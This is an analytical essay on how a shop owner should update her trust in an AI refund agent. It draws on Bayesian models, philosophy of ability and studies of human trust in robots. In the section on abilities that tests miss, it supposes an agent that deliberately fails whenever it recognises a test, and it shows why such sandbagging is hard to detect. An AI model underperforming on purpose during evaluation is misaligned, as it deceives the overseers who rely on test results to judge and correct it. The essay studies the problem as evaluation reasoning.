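A second pass raises her credence in the agent's ability to 0.999 if the clerk's mistakes are independent. It doesn't help if she repeats the same request and the clerk has a blind spot, such as passing every reply to certain requests, 2% of the total. Her credence then falls slightly, to about 0.95, because any reply to a request in the blind spot is certain to pass again, whereas an able agent might have failed the second time.

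Wrongly failing good work does the most harm to tests of reliability. If the clerk wrongly fails 2% of correct refunds, even a perfect agent has about a 0.2% chance of completing 298 checks without a recorded failure. To establish ability, the owner therefore needs a grader who rarely passes bad work, and to establish reliability, one who rarely fails good work. This is a reason to consider ability and reliability separately, but not to test them in a particular order.

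A run's transcript can also provide evidence that its grade leaves out. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that transcripts from tests that have become too easy to separate the best models by score still contain information about the models' capabilities. In some domains, this information was in the models' reasoning and tool use but not in their messages. A refund agent's log might show that it found the right order and applied the right rule before the payment service went down. The owner would record a failure, but after reading the log she should probably raise her credence both that the agent can handle refunds and that it usually will.

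She may not need a trial. Suppose the agent passes the order to a short program that subtracts earlier refunds from the price paid, and a programmer proves that this program gives the right amount for every valid order. The owner has credence 0.9 that the proof is sound and applies to the program she is running. If it is unsound or doesn't apply, she falls back on her split prior. Before the program has handled any orders, the proof raises her credence that it can calculate refunds from 0.5 to 0.95 (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5), and her credence that it does so more than 99% of the time from 0.005 to about 0.90 (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.005).

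Such a proof covers only the subtraction. The program could still receive the wrong order from the language model that reads customers' complaints, and it would be much harder to prove that the model reads them correctly. Goldhaber expects the highest levels of trust to require safety cases, structured arguments that a system can be trusted in a particular environment. These arguments can draw on test results as well as the system's design.

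### Whether "can" already means "dependably"

The split prior uses a very thin notion of ability. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin argue for a richer one. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts the same definition.

Harding and Sharadin reject the thin notion of ability with the example of UNIFORM, an imaginary model that ignores its input and picks every word at random. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any answer that a language model can produce, so under the thin notion it can do everything a language model can. But Harding and Sharadin think hardly any claims about its abilities are true. Because UNIFORM can succeed by chance, a single success is weak evidence of ability, and an account of ability has to require reliable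 success over a range of cases.

They add that reliable success is not enough to show ability. Their example is Kevin, who always sorts Ming vases from forgeries correctly. He may have seen all these vases before and memorised the labels, or he may be separating worn vases from well-preserved ones, when the worn ones happen to be the forgeries. In either case, his success doesn't show that he can detect forgeries. Similarly, a model told to answer "57" to everything isn't adding when it correctly answers 23 + 34.

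This is why the definition mentions trying. Harding and Sharadin count a model as trying to do X when X is the best explanation of its output, which does not assume that the model has a will. They propose a behavioural test for this. The output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when she changes something that doesn't. For example, a model that is adding will change its answer if 23 becomes 24, but not if "plus" replaces the plus sign.

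The shop's owner could use the same test. The refund should change if she changes the price on an order, but not if she makes the customer's message ruder. Harding and Sharadin's procedure is to give the model many such queries under several conditions, including different prompts, and to discard the outputs it produced without trying. The model has the ability if it reliably succeeds in the remaining outputs under at least one set of conditions.

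On this definition, ability already includes a kind of reliability, but the owner needs a different kind before she leaves the agent alone. Suppose that out of 100 requests in her shop, the agent tries to apply the policy to 70 and gets 69 of them right. For the other 30, it pays whatever the customer asks for, which happens to be correct 12 times. The agent succeeds 98.6% of the time when it tries, which may well be enough for ability. But the owner has to count every request, including those where it didn't try, and it gets only 81 of the 100 right.

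An agent can also be reliable in one setting without having the general ability. It might have memorised the correct refund for each of the shop's two hundred products without being able to apply the policy to a new one, and it would handle every request correctly until the catalogue changed. Harding and Sharadin allow for this by distinguishing a general ability from an ability in one setting. Kevin could earn a living at an auction house that sells only vases he has seen before, even though he lacks the general ability. Reliability in one setting therefore implies ability in that setting, but not the general ability that people often have in mind when they say "it can process refunds". The claim that reliability implies ability holds only if both words refer to the same task under the same conditions.

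Virtue epistemologists, who explain knowledge as success that comes from a thinker's competence, also build dependability into competence. Ernest Sosa treats a competence as a disposition to perform well, and the success rate it requires depends on the activity. A baseball player who hits safely about 30% of the time can be a competent hitter, but someone who falls off a bicycle on half of her rides cannot ride it. Sosa also separates three things a driver needs: the skill, which she keeps when asleep or drunk; being awake and sober; and a suitable road. Similarly, a refund agent that has the skill might fail because its memory is full of earlier conversations or because the order system is down.

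Some philosophers in this tradition apply the same idea to the person who trusts. They treat trusting as a performance that a person can do well or badly, and that succeeds when the trustee does what was expected. For example, an inspector relies on a curator with an excellent record. The curator secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to betray him, and the coin comes up in the inspector's favour. The inspector trusted competently, but his trust succeeded through luck rather than competence. The best kind of trust, on this account, also requires a sound sense of how reliable one's own judgement is. An owner with this sense would trust her impression of the agent on ordinary returns and ask for help with tax refunds, where she cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

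This account offers little support for testing ability first. It judges both the trustee's competence and the trustor's by whether they would succeed often enough in suitable conditions, so establishing competence already involves considering how dependable it is. Competence is still distinct from an owner's standard of reliability, since a 30% success rate is good for a baseball hitter but far too low for an AI agent that handles refunds.

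Definitions of ability based on trying have a well-known difficulty. Someone who would dance well if she tried may be unable to try, and someone else may be able to dance only when she isn't trying, because trying makes her nervous. Harding and Sharadin discuss a model trained so well that it never tries to write hate speech, whatever the prompt. Many people would say that it can no longer write hate speech, although it might still succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin suggest amending the definition so that a model has an ability if some action available to it would lead to the result. According to *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017), theories that treat ability as a disposition to succeed when trying have some of the same problems.

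### Lucky successes

Ordinary language leaves open how much a success proves about ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of someone who rolls a six with a fair die. In one sense she was able to roll a six, since she did, but she had no control over the result. Alfred Mele's *Agents' abilities* (2003) distinguishes a simple ability to do something, an ability to do it intentionally, and a more reliable ability associated with promising to do it, which someone needs if they promise to pay a customer by Friday.

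In *Chance, Ability, and Control*, Mandelkern (2024) defends the view that if you try to do something and succeed, you were able to do it. In one example, five-year-old Susie throws darts wildly and hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. Many philosophers deny that she is able to hit it on her next throw, because they think ability requires control and she has none. But when Mandelkern asks for the chance that she will be able to hit it, the natural answer is 0.1%. If ability required control, the answer should be zero, since everyone knows she lacks it.

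The argument concerns the ability to do something on a particular occasion. Mandelkern expects everyone to agree that one bullseye doesn't show that Susie can hit bullseyes in general. If the argument works, the owner's credence that her agent is able to handle the *next* request correctly equals her credence that it will do so if it tries. After ten successes, that credence is 0.92 if the agent always tries, although her credence that θ is above zero is 1. So for a single refund, she has no separate, easier question of ability to settle first, which is an odd consequence for the order claim.

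Other philosophers would resist this. *Does Success Entail Ability?* (2021) finds it compelling to infer ability from success when we look back at what someone did, but argues that the general principle has counterexamples, because someone *can* do something only if the action is in her control. For Malte Willer, ability requires a good chance of success if the person tries, which Susie doesn't have. Jaster's *Agents' Abilities* (2020) also analyses ability in terms of successful behaviour. Intuitions about machines are no firmer. *Ability, control, and chance* imagines a device that fires a dart in a random direction every minute, and reports being "somewhat tempted" to say that it is able to hit the bullseye on its next throw.

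An owner can avoid much of this dispute by modelling luck directly. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) describes a family of models, first developed for human test-takers, in which a person either has or hasn't mastered the skills a question requires. Someone who has mastered them answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the rate of slips, and someone who hasn't does so with probability g, the rate of lucky guesses.

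Suppose a customer has two cards on file and the agent must work out which one to refund. An agent without the skill guesses and is right half the time, so g = 0.5. An agent with the skill slips once in twenty requests, so s = 0.05. If the owner starts with even credence, one correct refund raises her credence in the skill only to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.5) ≈ 0.66

Five correct refunds in a row raise it to 0.96, while a single failure at the start would lower it to 0.09. Under this definition, ability takes several trials to establish, as reliability does, and a failure is stronger evidence than a success. The reverse was true with the split prior, because its definition of ability made one success conclusive.

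A success can also surprise the owner without being lucky. Kirley (2022) makes this distinction for intentional action, where a success may astonish even the person who achieves it without being a fluke. If an owner expects her agent to fail and it resolves a difficult dispute, her surprise reflects her prior belief. To find out whether the success was luck, she should give the agent similar disputes with some of the facts changed.

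### Abilities that tests miss

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against treating one failed item as a lack of capability, because the model may have had an unlucky run, the question may have been ambiguous, or the grading software may have misread the answer. It defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. This is another definition under which a single trial cannot establish ability.

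Poor prompts are a common reason that tests miss a model's abilities. Harding and Sharadin compare a model that fails because of a bad prompt to Kevin judging vases in poor light. Showing a model a few worked examples first may get it to attempt the right task, while asking it to reason step by step may make it more likely to succeed at a task it already attempts. They also cite a study in which splitting the input into pieces differently significantly improved language models' results on a set of abstract puzzles. The models were the same in each case, so judging them by their earlier failures would have underestimated what they could do.

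The owner's credence of 1/12 in ability depends on the assumption that the ten failures are independent, so she should try other prompts before relying on that credence.

An agent could also withhold effort. Suppose the owner has credence 0.45 that the agent is unable, 0.45 that it is able and cooperates (with θ spread evenly), and 0.10 that it is able but always fails on purpose when it recognises a test. After ten failures, her credence in ability is

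(0.45/11 + 0.10) / (0.45 + 0.45/11 + 0.10) ≈ 0.24

This is almost three times the earlier 1/12. More failures lower it only slightly, and never below 0.10/0.55 (about 0.18), because an agent that always fails on purpose produces the same record as one that cannot succeed.

Harding and Sharadin's procedure does not remove this difficulty. Discarding the outputs in which the model isn't trying is right in principle, but if the model never tries during tests, there are no outputs left to judge. They accept that conclusions are less secure when a model tries on only a narrow range of queries. They also suggest using further training to gather indirect evidence, since a model that succeeds after very little training probably had the ability already.

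The harm from overlooking an agent's ability depends on the task. An owner who wants an agent to process refunds loses little by rejecting one that could have done so under a better prompt, because she can buy another. But if she is checking whether the agent could send the customer file to a thief, she should worry about overlooking that ability. Harding and Sharadin note that for harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, even one situation in which a model succeeds may be a concern.

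### Reliable on easy cases, unable on hard ones

Suppose an agent handles 99.5% of ordinary returns correctly but never resolves a dispute that involves two currencies. It is reliable at one task and unable to do the other, so handling one return correctly doesn't show the owner whether it can resolve such disputes.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a way to represent such an agent. In item response theory, which psychologists use to design tests, the probability of success depends on the test-taker's ability and on the difficulty of the item. In the simplest version,

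P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

If the agent's ability is 5, it succeeds with probability 0.993 on an ordinary return with a difficulty of 0, and with probability 0.007 on a dispute with a difficulty of 10. The model has no separate quantity for reliability, so the difference between ability and difficulty measures both whether the agent can do a task and whether it does so dependably.

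In this version, ability can come before reliability as the agent develops. If successive updates gradually raise the agent's success rate on a given kind of dispute, that rate will pass 1% before it passes 99%. The owner does not have to establish ability and reliability in that order. If the first version of the agent she tests already succeeds 99.3% of the time, her checks can establish both together. She also does not have to wait until the agent can resolve two-currency disputes before she trusts it with ordinary returns.

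Some causes of failure don't fit on such a scale. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* points out that too much of a tendency can do as much harm as too little. A refund agent that never asks the customer a question has to guess, and one that keeps asking never finishes. Its owner has to look for the right amount of asking, which she cannot find by checking whether the agent is able to ask questions.

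### What remains of the order claim

As a matter of logic, an owner can never be more confident of reliability than of ability if both refer to the same task and conditions and set thresholds on the same θ. If she requires the same credence for both, she will establish ability no later than reliability, and may establish both at once. If she requires different credences, she may establish reliability first. The proof about the subtraction program gave her a credence of 0.95 in ability and 0.90 in reliability, so an owner who required 0.99 for ability and 0.90 for reliability would have established reliability but not yet ability.

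Evidence of ability does not have to come before evidence of reliability. A run of successes must include a first one, but that first success already counts towards reliability.

Conceptually, whether ability must be established before reliability depends on what "can" means. If a system can do a task whenever its success rate is above zero, ability is the simpler idea, and a single success establishes it. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, the order is closer to the reverse, because an owner must show that the agent succeeds dependably when it tries before she can say that it has the ability.

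Establishing ability before reliability is good practical advice when ability takes much less effort to test and wrongly rejecting a system does little harm. Both conditions often hold for a shop choosing a refund agent. They may both fail for someone who needs to show that an agent *cannot* leak the customer file. In that case, failed attempts at a leak are easy to collect but leave a lot of doubt about whether the agent could leak it.

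## How people's trust in AI compares with Bayesian updating

The shop's owner has so far revised her trust as Bayes' rule requires. Researchers have also studied how real people revise their trust, mostly in robots and drones, because someone who supervises one can rate it after every task. The results help test whether Bayesian updating describes people, but they are much weaker evidence about whether people ought to update this way, since people can fail to follow a correct rule.

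### Inferring trust from what people do

Researchers can't observe trust directly, so they estimate it from evidence such as people's ratings of their trust in a system, the moments when they take over from it, and their decisions to delegate a task to it. A model links these observations to a hidden level of trust that changes over time. Researchers then check how closely the model predicts ratings they held back, or how well it explains people's decisions compared with rival models.

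Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek published an influential model of this kind, OPTIMo (Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model), in 2015. It covers a supervisor who lets a robot work and occasionally takes over. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) lists the four kinds of data OPTIMo uses: whether the robot performed well, whether the supervisor intervened, how she says her trust has changed, if at all, and how she rates her trust from 0 to 1. OPTIMo combines them in a dynamic Bayesian network in which trust at each moment depends on the robot's performance and on trust a moment earlier, and affects what the supervisor does and reports.

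The refund agent's supplier could estimate the shop owner's trust in a similar way. Suppose he assumes that an owner overrides one refund in ten when her trust is high and one in two when it is low. He starts with a credence of 0.5 in each level of trust, then sees her override a refund. His credence that her trust is high falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.25), or about 0.17. He has used Bayes' rule to update his credence about her trust, without assuming that she used it to form that trust. OPTIMo is Bayesian in the same limited sense, so its success at predicting trust would not show that people are Bayesians.

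Xu and Dudek tested OPTIMo on a large group of roboticists and trained a separate version for each user. Xu (2016) reports in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* that OPTIMo predicted trust more accurately than several earlier models. However, roboticists know a lot about why robots fail, so other people may react differently to the same mistakes.

### A beta model of a person's trust

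Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, make a stronger assumption about the person. In their model she keeps something like the beta record of successes and failures, but each success adds a weight w_s to α and each failure adds a weight w_f to β, and the two weights may differ. Her predicted trust is α / (α + β). If the weights are equal, this is the credence of an ordinary Bayesian with some beta prior.

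Guo and Yang tested the model on data from an earlier experiment, in which 39 participants steered four simulated drones and looked for threats in the drones' pictures. The drones also raised alerts that were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one participant's ratings, Guo and Yang estimated typical starting values and weights from the other 38. They then fitted the model to that participant's ratings from the first ten trials, and added one more rating every ten trials after that.

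The beta model's root mean square error, a measure of typical error size, was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for an older time-series model and 0.139 for OPTIMo. The comparison puts OPTIMo at a disadvantage because Guo and Yang limited both rival models to the drones' performance history, leaving out information such as takeovers that OPTIMo was built to use. It would also be useful to compare the beta model with simply predicting that a participant's trust equals her latest rating, which might have worked well too because most participants' trust settled down after the early trials. More frequent ratings improved the beta model's predictions; its error was 0.059 with a rating every two trials and 0.085 with one every 25.

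### When failures count for more

For most participants, w_f was larger than w_s. A larger reaction to failure can be consistent with Bayes' rule. For example, if an owner starts from a uniform prior and has seen 18 successes and 2 failures, another success raises her credence by less than 0.01, while a failure lowers it by about 0.04.

Unequal weights do cause a departure, because they keep trust from settling at the system's success rate. If that rate is θ, trust in the beta model approaches

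θw_s / [θw_s + (1 − θ)w_f]

Guo and Yang illustrate their model with weights of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure. With those weights, trust settles well below the success rate, however long the record:

| Success rate | Trust settles at |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 0.70 | 0.48 |

Participants may have had accurate credences but not reported them as "trust". After every trial, they also reported how reliable they thought the drones were. Fitting the model to those answers would better test whether people update credences as Bayes' rule requires.

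### Oscillators and disbelievers

Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three groups by how well the model predicted their trust and how high that trust was. "Bayesian decision makers" adjusted their trust to the drones' performance, and their trust then stabilized. The trust of "oscillators" kept rising and falling. "Disbelievers" had low trust throughout, and four participants almost always gave very low ratings.

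These names can mislead, because people in the other two groups may also have followed Bayes' rule. For example, someone might start with a Beta(1, 1000) prior, as if she had already seen about a thousand failures. After 90 successes in 100 trials, her credence in the next success is 91/1,101, or about 0.08. She has updated correctly from an extreme prior, even though she looks like a disbeliever. Someone who thinks the drones' reliability keeps changing should give the latest results more weight, so her trust will go up and down like an oscillator's. The drones' reliability was constant, but she might have had no way of knowing that.

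A test of the beta model is a test of Bayes' rule combined with assumptions about people's priors and about whether they regard the trials as exchangeable. The model also assumes that each task either succeeds or fails and that the person learns the result immediately. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) adapts the approach to estimate how trust changes during a task. *TIP* (2023) extends trust modelling to teams of several people and robots, drawing on reputation systems in which a buyer can learn about a seller they have never dealt with.

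### Overall trust does not settle whether people delegate

A single trust rating may also leave out information people need to decide whether to delegate. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, asked 400 people online whether they would let a simulated drone choose where to go. Participants could overrule the drone but lost points for doing so. They played five rounds of a search task and saw the results, then made decisions about mapping and fire-fighting without seeing any.

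Xie and colleagues varied how capable the drone was and how much risk it took. In the search task, the capable drone succeeded 100% of the time in clear weather, 83% in rain and 66% in thunderstorms. The less capable drone succeeded 66% of the time in clear weather and never in rain or thunderstorms. A cautious drone tended to choose locations where it was likely to succeed, and a bold one went for more targets at a higher risk of failure. Half the participants thought they were working with a robot, and the other half thought another person was steering the drone.

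Participants could tell these qualities apart fairly well. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the capable drones an average of 0.52 for capability and the others 0.29. They rated the bold drones 0.66 for risk-taking and the cautious ones 0.42. The cautious drone with low capability was the hardest to recognise, because it avoided bad weather and so avoided many of the failures that would have revealed its low capability. Among people who thought they had a human partner, only 25% identified it correctly, and 52.5% took it for a cautious drone with high capability.

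In the robot group, people who rated the drone higher for capability and risk-taking also tended to report more overall trust in it. But their decisions to delegate depended on whether the drone's perceived risk-taking matched their own preference. In the fitted model, from the lowest to the highest risk-taking rating, the odds of delegating fell by a factor of about 6 for people who preferred the safer option and rose by a factor of about 9 for people who preferred the riskier one.

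Xie and colleagues compared several models of these decisions using AIC and BIC, two scores that are lower when a model fits well and higher when it uses extra variables. The model with the lower score is better, and a difference of more than 10 is usually considered strong evidence in its favour. "Residual trust" is the part of the overall trust rating that capability and intention do not explain.

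| Model of the decision | AIC above the best | BIC above the best |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, intention, residual trust and preference | 0 | 0 |
| Without residual trust | 37 | 32 |
| Without capability | 39 | 28 |
| Overall trust alone | 82 | 60 |
| Without intention | 84 | 67 |

Overall trust alone does badly, though this may be partly because it leaves out the participants' own preferences. People who thought they had a human partner reported more trust but were not significantly more likely to delegate.

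This result counts against using one general trust score to predict behaviour, but not against defining trust as a credence about a stated task. A cautious participant cares about the probability that the drone will go to the safer place and succeed there, which depends on both its intention and its capability. Given that probability, whether she should delegate depends on the points at stake. Xie and colleagues asked participants to predict the drone's choice and whether it would succeed, but each question allowed only two answers, so the data cannot show whether participants combined their credences correctly.

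### From familiar tasks to new ones

Owners often have to decide whether to trust their agent with tasks they have never seen it do. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), by Harold Soh and colleagues, reports that how much people's trust in a robot carries over from one task to another depends on how similar and how difficult the tasks seem, and on how the robot performed on the task they saw.

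One of their models is a Gaussian process, in which the person's estimates for two tasks correlate more strongly the more similar the tasks are. Suppose the shop's owner has never seen her agent work, and is equally unsure how well it would do at ordinary returns, exchanges and disputes. Her estimates for returns and exchanges have a correlation of 0.8, and those for returns and disputes have a correlation of 0.2. If she watches some returns and raises her estimate for them by 10 points, she should raise her estimate for exchanges by 8 and for disputes by 2.

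Xie and colleagues found that people carry beliefs about capability and beliefs about intention from one task to another separately. Searching and mapping required the same capability, and ratings of capability changed by 0.14 on average between them, compared with 0.17 between searching and fire-fighting. Searching and fire-fighting involved the same choice between safety and risk, and ratings of intention changed by 0.16 between them, compared with 0.22 between searching and mapping. The differences are small but statistically significant. An owner who finds that her agent tries to please customers might similarly expect it to do so in every task, even where she doesn't know how skilled it is.

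People may misjudge a language model if they assume its abilities are correlated in the way a person's are. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people use a model's right and wrong answers to judge how it will do on other questions. These judgements were consistent enough for software to predict, but the models' strengths did not always follow the pattern people expected. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

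An invented example shows how this can happen. An owner gives her old agent only ordinary returns, 100 a week, and it gets 98% of them right. A new agent gets 99% of them right. She has seen it settle a difficult dispute, so she also gives it 50 warranty claims a week, expecting it to get 99% of those right too. It gets 90% right, which is still better than the old agent would have done. She earns $4 for each return or claim handled correctly.

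| Cost of a failure | Old agent, returns only | New agent, returns and warranty claims |
|---|---|---|
| $16 | $360 a week | $480 a week |
| $95 | $202 a week | $6 a week |

The new agent is better at both jobs, but when failures cost $95 she earns less with it because she trusts it with the wrong work.

GPT-4 is an old model, so the study doesn't show how well people choose tasks for the latest models. Greater capability won't necessarily solve the problem, because people may give more capable models harder tasks.

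### When perceived accuracy drifts

People can also misjudge a system on a task they have watched it do many times. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) report an experiment with a simulated system that draws boxes around objects in pictures. Some participants only marked its answers as right or wrong, while others corrected the boxes. Those who corrected boxes thought the system was significantly less accurate, and they trusted it less. Whether participants believed the system was learning from their feedback made no significant difference.

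All the groups thought the system became less accurate over time, although its true accuracy stayed the same. In two further experiments, in which the system identified the topic of a text, every group thought it became more accurate, although its true accuracy was again constant.

A Bayesian's estimate of a system's accuracy can also drift while the accuracy stays the same, so a change in the estimate doesn't show that the system changed. If an owner starts out too optimistic, her estimate should fall as she sees more of the system's results. But this explains both sets of findings only if people began with too much confidence in the picture system and too little in the text system. The effect of correcting boxes is harder to interpret, because someone who has to move a box may notice small errors that others miss, and so have different evidence about the same system. If a shop asks its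 clerks to correct the agent's refunds, the work may still lower their trust by more than the error rate justifies.

### Calibrated and appropriate trust

To call someone's trust too low or too high, we need to compare it with something. Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021), in *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness*, define trust as a belief about the trustee's trustworthiness, and call it appropriate when that belief corresponds to the trustee's actual trustworthiness. For a credence c in a task with success rate θ, this gives three cases:

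- Appropriate trust: c = θ
- Over-trust: c > θ
- Under-trust: c < θ

In practice one would allow a small margin around equality.

Centeio Jorge and colleagues also give a formal test that an artificial agent could use, but as printed it compares the wrong quantities. It classifies a human teammate's trust as off target if the agent believes that its own trustworthiness differs from the human's trustworthiness. Suppose a refund agent gets 95% of requests right, a clerk gets 80% right, and each knows both figures. Each trusts the other the right amount, but the test would classify the clerk's trust as off target. The surrounding text suggests they meant to compare the agent's belief about its own trustworthiness with its belief about how much the human trusts it.

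*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found that researchers have no single definition of appropriate trust. "Calibrated" trust often means the same thing, but some early work used it for a match between the system's reliability and people's *reliance* on it. Trust and reliance can differ. In a 1994 study that the review describes, information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

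John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 account adds resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in what a system can do. Suppose an agent handles equal numbers of returns and disputes, and gets 99% of the returns and 61% of the disputes right. An owner with a credence of 0.80 that it will handle any given request correctly is right on average. But her trust has no resolution, so she over-trusts the agent with disputes and under-trusts it with returns.

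Even with good resolution, people can make bad decisions in individual cases. Several of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed look instead at whether people accept a system's correct advice and reject its incorrect advice. The 22 studies tested various ways to help people do this. Raees and Papangelis count seven with a positive effect, five with a negative effect and six with no explicit effect. Twenty of the studies used novices, so they provide little evidence about experts.

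Trust can also be justified without being appropriate. An owner who reaches a credence of 0.864 from a short record has reasoned correctly, but she under-trusts the agent if its true success rate is 0.95.

### Measuring a gap between two estimates

Nobody can observe θ directly, so measuring over-trust requires estimating it. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that tries to detect over-trust and under-trust during a conversation. It estimates how much the user trusts it and subtracts an estimate of its own trustworthiness. A difference above a chosen threshold counts as over-trust, and one below the negative of that threshold counts as under-trust.

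Both numbers are open to doubt. The estimate of the user's trust depends mostly on whether she adopts the chatbot's answers, but people also adopt answers they doubt. The estimate of trustworthiness starts from a general benchmark rather than the task at hand, and changes when an observer judges that an event should raise or lower trust. It does not measure whether the answers are correct.

Subtracting one estimate from the other also hides how much evidence supports them. Suppose the shop's owner has a credence of 0.80 in her agent, and the threshold is 0.05. The test classifies her as under-trusting after either 18 successes and 2 failures or 180 successes and 20 failures. But only the longer record makes it nearly certain that θ is above 0.80. After the shorter record, checking more refunds would be better than telling her to trust the agent more.

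Ding and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 144 recorded steps in 15 sessions. They recommend comparing the evidence rather than two numbers derived from it. Their chatbot was designed to respond to over-trust with explanations, but corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases where they were tried. Six cases are too few to show that corrections generally work better than explanations.

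An estimate of someone's trust can also help a robot increase it. Xu describes robots that detect a loss of trust and try to win it back, and *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) describes a robot that plans its actions partly for their effect on trust. When clearing a table, such a robot may start with the plastic bottles and leave the wine glass until the person trusts it more. The added trust is useful if the robot can handle the glass. But success with bottles is weak evidence that it can, so someone who ignores the difference in difficulty will over-trust a clumsy robot.

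### Should people update as Bayes' rule says?

Bayesian updating describes people's trust only roughly. Most participants in the drone experiment trusted the drones more after successes and less after failures, and their trust became more stable as the record grew. Whether trust changes by the exact amounts Bayes' rule predicts is harder to test, because a suitable prior and suitable assumptions about change can make many patterns of trust look Bayesian. A strict test would ask people for their credences beforehand, tell them how probable each result is under each hypothesis, and compare their new credences with the calculated ones. Zahedi and colleagues did part of this by giving participants a prior for the block-lifting robot, but they measured trust with a questionnaire.

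Whether people *ought* to use Bayesian updating depends on the consequences of not doing so. Suppose an owner gives each success a weight of 20 and each failure a weight of 50, and her agent gets 90% of refunds right. Her trust settles at 0.78. If a success earns $4 and a failure costs $16, she needs a credence of 0.80 to switch the agent on, so she never does and gives up an average of $2 per request. More evidence will not help her, because the unequal weights keep her trust at 0.78. An owner who weighted both equally would eventually learn that the agent was worth using.

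The threshold of 0.80 already reflects the higher cost of failures. If she also lowers her credence by giving failures extra weight because of that cost, she counts the same $16 twice. She does have a good reason to give a particular failure more weight if she learns more about the agent from it than from a typical success, for example that the agent ignores part of the refund policy. Bayes' rule accounts for this through the likelihoods.
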